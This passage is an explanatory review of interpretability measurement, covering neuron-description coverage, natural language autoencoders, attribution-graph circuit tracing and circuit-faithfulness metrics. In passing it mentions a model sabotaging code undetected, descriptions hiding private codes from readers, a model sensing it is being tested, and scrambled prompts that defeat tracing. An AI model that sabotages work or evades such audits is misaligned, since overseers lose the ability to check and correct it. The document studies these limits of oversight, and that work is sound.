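His case rests on a new interpretation of a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. The neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a standard example of a network packing unrelated concepts into one unit, and many explained it by superposition. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. This description correctly predicted that the neuron would also respond to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

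Cammarata believes that many other neurons only look like mixtures because of what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and grows related ones during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some strings of computer code and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found that they also contained "pr" words.

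*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives some support to his doubts about superposition. It notes that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models and that neurons with several meanings don't prove it. Methods such as SAEs can also find interpretable features when there is no superposition, so their success doesn't prove it either.

### What "one main job" allows

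The jump from 1.7% to 70% is far too large to be due to chance. At 1.7%, a random sample of 500 neurons would contain eight or nine that passed, and Cammarata counts about 350. The sampling error on the 70% figure is about four percentage points in either direction.

The two figures measure different things. In 2023 a neuron passed if a description predicted its activations token by token. In 2026 it passed if it had one main meaning, even if that meaning predicted its activations poorly. The essay mentions a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. That description could well be accurate, but predictions based on it of the neuron's activation on each word of a product review would often be wrong. Assuming the 2023 test used the same score as the 0.8 discussed above, its pass mark was lower, because 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons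 is about 5,200 and only about 1,000 reached 0.8.

The 2026 count makes passing easier by allowing for small offshoots and by grouping the meanings of a neuron that means two or three things, which the essay recommends because the network treats those meanings as similar. Whether they are similar is a matter of judgement. The history of the "iy" neuron, for example, explains why it responds to "do it yourself", but nobody who knew only that it detects "iy" would predict that response. The V-shape description is much better in this respect, because people can use it to predict which new images will activate the neuron.

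The categories quoted for Qwen3-32B are one job, two related jobs, and not yet understood. Their shares add up to about 100%, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs has no category of its own. An auditor who finds one has to either file it as not yet understood or keep looking for a connection, which an inventive enough auditor can find between almost any two jobs.

Counting poles instead of neurons may raise the figure further. Cammarata seems to mean that the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation count separately. If so, a neuron that responds to Texas in one direction and plumbing in the other would count as two poles with one meaning each, instead of one neuron with two meanings. The 2023 test left out negative activations.

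Some of the increase surely reflects real progress, because current AI tools write much better descriptions than GPT-4 could in 2023. Researchers could find out how much with a small experiment that scores Cammarata's descriptions of the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons using the 2023 procedure. If most of them passed, the old figure was low mainly because the descriptions were poor, but if few did, the new figure is high mainly because the standard is looser. Until someone does this, Mowshowitz is right to conclude in *I Can See Everything* that the field has not made a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

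### The reaction to Cammarata's essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still seem to him to have more than one meaning.

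He also raises an objection that would apply even if every description were correct. According to the Hindustan Times, he argues that people may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and nobody can list what each pair does, let alone each larger group.

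Most of those pairs probably do nothing special together, so the number overstates the work. Some evidence suggests that researchers can find the groups that matter. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, for small groups of neurons that support the same computation, without choosing the behaviours in advance. It found thousands of groups, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons in one layer passed tests of being both necessary and sufficient. That is encouraging for a method that starts from neurons, but it found no such group on the remaining prompts.

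Cammarata responds to the problem of scale by arguing that understanding some parts of a network makes the others easier to understand, just as each piece placed in a jigsaw puzzle limits where the others can go. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part that matters most, such as whatever produces deception. The argument is plausible, because the descriptions can be checked against the weights. If one neuron responds to Texas and strongly activates another, a description of the second neuron as responding to French cooking is probably wrong. But this helps only if someone carries out such checks, and a figure for how many neurons have one main job doesn't include them.

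Much of the enthusiasm came from people outside interpretability, including OpenAI employees who called the essay a historic moment. Cammarata describes it as a working hypothesis, and IBTimes UK reported that a technical paper with more detail on the language models was still to come. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata has since revised the essay to make clear that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. This small concession matters for counting correctly described parts because it leaves open whether such a neuron has one meaning or two.

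### Accounting for 90% of the optimization

A 2023 proposal on an AI safety forum would set a much higher standard. Researchers would divide a model into parts of any kind they like. For almost any part picked at random, they should then be able to explain 90% of the optimization applied to it. Optimization here means how much training narrowed the possible settings of the weights to ones that perform well.

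The proposal translates this roughly into training compute, so an explanation of a whole model would need a compute-equivalent score of 90%. Under the illustrative scaling law from the previous section, this means that loss rises from 2 to only about 2.01, or that 99.9% of the loss is recovered against a baseline of 13. The SAE for GPT-4 scored 10% on the same scale, and that score didn't require correct descriptions of its features.

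For a single part, the 90% standard has to refer to the part's own contribution, because a model with one neuron deleted would usually still score well over 90%, as Pythia-2.8B did with one of its attention blocks removed. There is no agreed way to measure that contribution. In the proposal's one example, researchers who studied curve detectors, neurons in an image model that respond to curved edges, could explain about 50% of the loss. The proposal estimates that this is probably well under 10% of the optimization, because the last improvements in loss take by far the most training.

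It also requires that the missing 10% not be predictably more important than the rest. A description that covered a neuron's everyday activity but left out its role in deceiving users would fail, however small that role was. This addresses a weakness of average scores, but it is hard to show that the missing part is unimportant without knowing what it does.

The author of the proposal also estimated how long a full explanation would be. Human concepts allow some compression, but only up to a point, so the explanation could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model, measured in bits. At 10 bits per word, the calculation for a model with a trillion parameters is:

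1,000,000,000,000 bits / 1,000 / 10 = 100,000,000 words

That is about 200,000 pages. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need a little over three years to read it, which is long but not absurd.

The calculation counts only one bit for each parameter, but developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits. At 16 bits, the explanation would be 1.6 billion words long and take 53 years to read. The true figure is probably between the two, since much of the precision in the stored numbers makes no difference to the model's behaviour. The factor of 1,000 is also a guess, and the proposal treats it as an upper limit on compression, so the explanation could be much longer.

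By the same method, describing GPT-2 XL takes at least 150,000 words, or half a word per neuron, at one bit for each of its roughly 1.5 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the minimum is about eight words per neuron. A list with a ten-word description of every neuron would be longer than either minimum, so length alone doesn't rule out the kind of catalogue Cammarata has in mind. The harder question is whether short descriptions can be accurate enough to meet the 90% standard.

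A reader who replied to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that any such explanation would let a person answer arbitrary questions about a model. AI systems inherit much of reality's detail, more than anyone could hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant part doesn't fully solve the problem, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer.

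### Good descriptions of untrained networks

A correct description may also reveal less about a model than it seems to. For example, descriptions of SAE features often score about as well for transformers with random weights as for trained ones.

Even in a random network, each token starts with its own vector, and the layers scramble these vectors without making them all alike, so some direction in the activations will respond to the word "Texas" and little else. The description "responds to the word Texas" is true and would pass the 2023 test, but it reflects the text that went into the network, not anything the network has learned. One explanation the researchers suggest is that language already contains many overlapping concepts, each of which appears rarely, and that a random network mostly preserves this structure.

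Online commenters compared the result to a well-known brain-imaging study in which a scan of a dead salmon seemed to show brain activity because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter accepts the finding but reports that other interpretability researchers attribute part of it to the program that wrote and scored the descriptions. A program that rewards simple descriptions of single words will score random networks well, because they have many features of that kind. The researchers who ran the experiment accept that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but they object that average scores often fail to show whether an SAE has found those features.

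Researchers can address this by running the same test on a network with random weights and reporting both results. Coverage of 90% in Qwen3-32B would be impressive if the same auditors, not knowing which network they were examining, found one main job for only 10% of the neurons in a copy with random weights. If they found one for 80%, most of the 90% would reflect the structure of language and the auditors' skill at spotting patterns. The more abstract neurons in Cammarata's essay, such as the one for bargain purchases, would presumably be hard to find in a random network, so this control might well support him.

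### Text that can rebuild an activation

Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe a whole activation vector in a few short pieces of English, so they don't require deciding how to divide a model into parts. They also come with an automatic test of the description.

As Šekrst and Geld explain, researchers make two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. Researchers usually measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the error measure that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

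For three versions of Claude, including Claude Opus 4.6, the result was about 0.6 to 0.8. This is similar to the share of variation that a neuron description accounts for when it scores between 0.8 and 0.9 on the 2023 test. Each autoencoder covers one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without being true. If the verbalizer wrote "thinking about oil" whenever the model was representing Texas, the reconstructor, which trains alongside it, would learn to turn that phrase into the Texas activation. The score would be excellent, but the description would mislead readers. Reconstruction only requires that different activations get different descriptions.

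Anthropic's researchers took precautions against this. Before the main training, they trained the verbalizer on summaries Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation, and they later penalized it for moving too far from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable and probably discourages private codes like the one about oil, but it doesn't reward accuracy. A summary of the preceding text could also help to rebuild an activation without revealing anything about what the model was going to do with it.

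The 2023 test is safer in this respect. GPT-4 was not trained on the neuron whose activations it predicted, so it could only read the description in its ordinary sense, and "thinking about oil" would have led it to the wrong predictions. Researchers could test natural language autoencoders the same way, by giving the descriptions to a reader that was not trained with the verbalizer.

Anthropic's own case studies also rely on other evidence. Before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description indicated that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating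 an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information, but Šekrst and Geld show that such results may not establish that the wording is correct. The researchers also used the method to look for signs that Claude believed it was being tested. As expected, the signs became stronger when they made the prompts less realistic and weaker when they made them more realistic. But an activation that only responded to how artificial a prompt looked would have changed in the same way. Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and confirming any findings by other methods.

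## How many prompts can be traced from input to answer

Correct descriptions of every neuron or feature would still leave out how a model gets from a question to an answer. That depends on which parts affect which others, and the connections that matter change from one prompt to the next. Some researchers therefore count prompts instead of parts:

share traced = prompts whose computation someone can follow from input to answer / prompts tried

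Most of the evidence comes from circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas graph. Anthropic published it in March 2025 in two papers, one by Ameisen and colleagues on the method and one by Lindsey and colleagues on its findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The success rates in these papers range from about 25% to 80%, mainly because they measure different things.

### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small research model with 18 layers. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an invented organization, the model completes the acronym with "DAG".

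Before tracing anything, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which they can then use for every prompt. Where an ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

imitated MLP output at layer L = sum of contributions from active features at layers 1 to L

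Training reduces the difference between the imitated and real outputs while penalizing active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%, so the imitation was clearly worse for the model that people used.

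The researchers then replace all the MLPs at once with the transcoder and leave the attention layers as they are. Errors build up because each layer now receives approximate inputs. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, because the rest would have been too easy. The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

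A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time can't reliably explain any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how strongly each position drew on every other position) and the scaling factors that keep its vectors at a manageable size. They hold both fixed, and at every layer and position they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the replacement's imitation of it.

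The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt it was built for, because error terms make up any difference. Even a useless transcoder would pass this test, with enormous error terms. It is more useful to measure how much of the computation passes through features and how much comes from the error terms.

Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors also makes the arithmetic simple. One feature's direct effect on another becomes proportional to its activation:

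contribution of feature A to feature B = activation of A × weight from A to B

An attribution graph records these contributions as connections between nodes. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one connection in 500.

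A researcher then labels the surviving features by reading texts that activate them and checking which tokens they promote. Several features often play the same role on a prompt, so the researcher groups them. For example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but here they matter only because the word starts with D. In the finished graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying their own first letter in the right position, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG".

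The last step is to test the graph by changing features in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the "Group" features, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1% and the model produced other acronyms containing "DA".

### The replacement and completeness scores

Error terms have no inputs in the graph and nobody can interpret them, so anyone tracing a path backwards has to stop at one. Ameisen and colleagues use this to score graphs. They divide the absolute value of each contribution by the total for the node that receives it, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it.

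replacement score = strength of all paths from tokens to the output / strength of all paths from tokens or error terms to the output

completeness score = average share of a node's inputs that come from tokens or features, weighting each node by its influence on the output

A tiny invented graph for the Dallas prompt shows the difference.

| Node | Its inputs |
|---|---|
| "Austin" (the output) | 0.5 from Texas, 0.3 from "say a capital", 0.2 from error |
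| Texas | 0.6 from the token "Dallas", 0.4 from error |
| "say a capital" | 0.9 from the token "capital", 0.1 from error |

The path from "Dallas" through Texas to "Austin" has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The path from "capital" has a strength of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. All paths together have a strength of 1, so the replacement score is 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.57. The other 0.43 comes from paths that begin in error terms.

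For completeness, the output has a weight of 1, Texas 0.5 and "say a capital" 0.3. The shares of their inputs that don't come from error are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9:

(1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 1.37 / 1.8 = 0.76

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts Texas's contribution to "Austin" even though 40% of what activated Texas is unexplained. The replacement score counts only paths that someone can trace back to the prompt.

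Switching from ordinary to cross-layer transcoders with the same total number of features raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61 on one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts, but they show those averages only in a chart. They report that this switch made a bigger difference than any other method they compared, so the direction of the effect is well supported, but 0.37 and 0.61 are only one example of it.

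On the same prompt, completeness hardly changed, rising from 0.78 to 0.80. Path length probably explains the contrast. On another prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path from token to output took 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. If 78% of the inputs are explained at each of 3.7 steps, about 40% of the total strength reaches the tokens (0.78^3.7). If 80% are explained at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% does (0.80^2.3). This calculation mixes two prompts, but the results are close to the reported scores, which suggests that most of the gain came from shorter paths.

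A graph with fewer steps is easier to read, but its steps may not be the ones the original model takes. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at the first layer. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also strengthened one another. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. Training penalizes active features, so it rewards a cross-layer transcoder for leaving out an intermediate step whenever the transcoder can imitate the later outputs without it. Leaving out steps also tends to raise the replacement score.

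The averages over 260 prompts are for unpruned graphs, which are too large to read. Pruning the graphs lowers their scores when researchers count the removed nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left after default pruning, and 0.58 with 27 nodes, about the number that fits in a diagram.

Even a replacement score of 1 would leave out part of the computation, because the graph takes the attention patterns as given. It also would not show whether the labels are correct.

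### What "satisfying insight" means

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs provided "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This may be the closest thing to a published coverage figure for a commercial model. They say the share is difficult to quantify precisely, and they give neither the number of prompts nor a rule for deciding what is satisfying.

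The researchers who developed the method also chose the prompts and judged the results. They describe their published case studies as successes and as a biased sample shaped by what their tools can detect. It is unclear whether the choice of prompts raises or lowers the overall estimate. Researchers looking for good examples may favour short, clear questions that suit the method, but they may also favour interesting behaviour, which is harder to explain than the routine tokens that make up most text.

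Ameisen and colleagues give examples of what goes wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it correctly chooses B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active just after "(b)" in the question, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model does that through attention, which the graph holds fixed. Investigating manually, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but they still had to guess at much of the mechanism.

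The same limitation affects a much simpler task. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that attention selected that word because it had followed "Aunt". Older methods had explained this mechanism in tiny models, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graph could be seen as a step backwards here.

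Error terms can also block a trace. When someone asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the features for refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This is a worry for safety teams because attackers often use unusual text on purpose.

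Graphs also normally include only active features, but a model's answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to explain why those features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which worked because they already had an idea of what to compare.

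Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned at all. A low success rate can therefore partly reflect the absence of mechanisms that researchers expected to find.

### Why a quarter of prompts is not a quarter of behaviour

A satisfying graph explains only part of the model's computation on its prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the share of computation explained across all the prompts they tried must be much lower than a quarter.

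A graph also explains only one prompt, and its parts may not carry over to similar prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In a joint report from Anthropic and four other organizations later in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, for example, but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general.

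The success rate could vary several-fold depending on which prompts are tested. Suppose that graphs work on 60% of short factual questions and 5% of all other prompts. If short factual questions make up 36% of the tested prompts, the overall success rate is about 25%. If they make up only 4% of the prompts users send, the rate in ordinary use is about 7%, with the same method and model.

Researchers could measure the rate in ordinary use directly. They would draw prompts at random from real conversations, pick an output token at random in each, and have people who didn't build the tool judge the graphs by a written rule. With 200 prompts, a result of 25% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The existing figures come from quite different samples:

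| What researchers counted | Where they looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model had the same most likely token | Ordinary text, 18-layer model, tokens it predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | About 50% |
| Path strength that began in tokens | One prompt, 18-layer model | 61% |
| Graphs that gave satisfying insight | Prompts the team tried in Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% |
| Poems with features for planned words | Poems the team examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku | About half |

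### One token or a whole answer

Every result in the table except the one for poems concerns single tokens, while people usually want to understand whole answers. If researchers can explain each token with a probability of 99%, and success on one token is independent of success on the others, the chance of explaining every token in a 1,000-token answer is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%

If success on each token is independent, researchers would need to explain 99.93% of tokens to completely explain half of all 1,000-token answers. With a success rate of 25%, they would completely explain about one ten-token answer in a million.

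Failures are probably not independent. They are likely to cluster, since the transcoder would fail repeatedly on an answer in scrambled text but might not fail at all on a plain one. With a 99% success rate per token, 99% of answers would be fully explained if all the failures fell in one answer out of a hundred, but none would be if the failures were spread evenly, with ten in every answer. Readers can therefore infer little about whole answers from a per-token rate unless researchers also report how the failures are distributed.

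It is also debatable whether researchers should have to explain every token. Many tokens follow from grammar or repeat something in the prompt, and few people need an explanation for a word like "the". Often a few tokens determine the important part of an answer. If there were five such tokens, a method that could explain each one 99% of the time would explain all five about 95% of the time. To find out why a model refused a request, a researcher may need to trace only the first word or two of the refusal.

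This defence works well for questions about known behaviour. It is weaker for a safety audit, because the auditor has to know which tokens are decisive before looking. A model could sabotage a program by writing "<" where "<=" belonged, and that token would look as routine as its neighbours. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing wrong would lower the estimated danger only modestly.

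In another respect, explaining every token is too weak a criterion. The graph for the 500th token takes the previous 499 as given, so 1,000 good graphs might still not explain why an argument reached its conclusion. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's poem about a hungry man, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break before the line that ends with that word. They influenced the words in between, and the graph for each of those words would be hard to understand without knowing that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit".

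Tracing whole answers would also take a lot of work. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can usually see the overall picture in a successful graph within one to two hours, not counting further tests. At that speed, with one graph per token, a 1,000-token answer would take one person six months to a year of full-time work.

### Replications and newer versions

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released the method as open-source software, and several other groups have since reproduced it on small models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the replications recovered many of the original findings but also had some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. Gemma 2 2B, for example, also gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, and it has a direct shortcut between the two cities. In many cases, though, there were too many error terms to trace the important circuits. By the time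 of the joint report, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' features. Users pick their own prompts, so even a success rate for all 7,000 graphs wouldn't describe a random sample of prompts.

Researchers can improve a replacement model's performance without making more of the computation traceable. In the joint report, one group trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a direct linear connection to the transcoders also reduced reconstruction error without improving the replacement score in GPT-2.

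Two traces of the same behaviour can also differ. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Its graph contained features that suppress smaller numbers when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and others that promote large numbers whatever the first year is. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. The joint report notes that these findings differ somewhat from an earlier account of the same mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* suggests that sparse models may break up a computation in their own way.

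A person could also be fully satisfied with the attribution graph for each addition problem and still miss the general method that connects them. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix, a coiled shape like a spring, and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead contain lookup tables, with separate features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think that transcoders can break up geometric structures like the helix.

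Newer work tries to include attention. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed "complete replacement models", which replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs with more readable parts. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In principle, they could reveal what is missing from the World War II example. It is still unknown how many more prompts they make traceable, and the new kind of node gives a person more to read.

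Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits through MLP neurons instead of transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders in tests that set weak neuron activations to zero. If the newer result holds up, it would remove a major source of failure, because a graph made of the model's own neurons needs no error terms to correct for a transcoder's inaccuracies. Researchers would still have to interpret the neurons, so the method depends on whether most of them have one clear meaning, which is disputed.

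The size of the models that can be traced has grown more slowly than the models themselves. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier public tools. Training the transcoders also takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one high-end processor would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion, though the larger run also uses more features and more training data.

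Long texts are even harder to trace. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows in proportion to input length, and that the table of their effects on one another becomes too large to handle. With 235 active features per token, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features, and the table has 22 million entries. At 1,000 tokens, there are 235,000 active features and 55 billion entries. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and the joint report lists graphs for texts of that length as an open question. Nobody appears to have published an update to the one-quarter estimate for a newer commercial model or one that reasons at length.

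## Whether an explanation gives the real cause

Any circuit, including one taken from an attribution graph, may name the wrong causes. Researchers who test one by changing parts of the model can check it for four properties:

- Sufficiency: when they ablate everything outside the circuit, the model still performs the task.
- Necessity: when they ablate the circuit and leave the rest intact, the model fails.
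- Completeness: the circuit behaves like the whole model, and still does after they remove the same parts from both.
- Minimality: every part of the circuit affects the result, at least once certain other parts are gone.

Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean sufficiency alone, and report it as the share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps.

### A circuit with a spare part

Suppose a toy model has to detect whether a name occurs twice in a sentence. Parts A and B can each do this alone, and the model answers "yes" if either is active, so they form an OR gate. A researcher who has found only A can ablate B without changing the model's answers, so A is sufficient. But ablating A doesn't change the answers either, because B still works, so A isn't necessary.

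The completeness test also reveals that the circuit is missing B. If the researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and fails, while the model still succeeds through B.

| Proposed circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and an unused part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

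Removing A from the circuit in the middle row has no effect unless B is also removed, which is why the definition of minimality refers to other parts.

An AND gate, which is active only if both its inputs are, has the opposite problem. Each input is necessary, but neither is sufficient on its own.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the smallest sufficient circuit contains every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate. Searching for small, sufficient circuits therefore favors leaving out an OR gate's other inputs, and the search program may keep a different input each time it runs. Most such programs start from a normal prompt and replace activations with those from an altered prompt, which can't recover all of an OR gate. Starting from the altered prompt and restoring the normal activations recovers OR gates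 but misses parts of AND gates, so Chen and colleagues combine the two methods.

### The name-completion circuit and self-repair

Language models contain backup components. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that form its attention layers. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

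Performance was measured by the logit difference, where a logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. In the full model, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. With the heads outside the circuit ablated, the difference was 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Whatever the cause, self-repair means an ablation can have little effect even when the ablated part normally accounts for most of the behavior being studied.

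"Interpretability in the Wild" added eight backup heads to its circuit and then tested the circuit for completeness, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model has a similar effect. The 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the paper sampled some at random and also removed whole groups of heads with the same function. Neither method found a serious gap. But a search for the most damaging subsets found some whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something the model can use.

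A test of sufficiency alone would have ranked a worse explanation higher. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit also lacked some "negative" heads that lower the right answer's logit, perhaps to make the model less confident when it is wrong. Leaving out such heads can raise a circuit's score, even above 100% of the whole model's.

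The 87% also depends on parts of the model that the circuit doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs intact, and when they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### What replaces an ablated part

The value that researchers put in place of an ablated part determines what the circuit has to explain.

Wang and colleagues used replacement values averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages don't contain information about which name is right, but they keep what the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. Suppose a feature for "a name comes next" has a value of 1 on all these sentences and averages 0.02 over the training text. Replacing it with its average over these sentences leaves it at 1,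 so the circuit can omit everything that computes it. Replacing it with the training average almost erases it, so the circuit must include the parts that compute it.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six such choices, including whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, and whether to do so at every token. Each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed combined these choices differently. When they retested the 2022 circuit, ablating connections instead of heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in one version. Using activations from another prompt instead of an average lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%.

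A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. For example, if the whole model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5, dividing the averages gives 3.5 / 4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 500%) / 2, or about 288%. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead.

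Scores also varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

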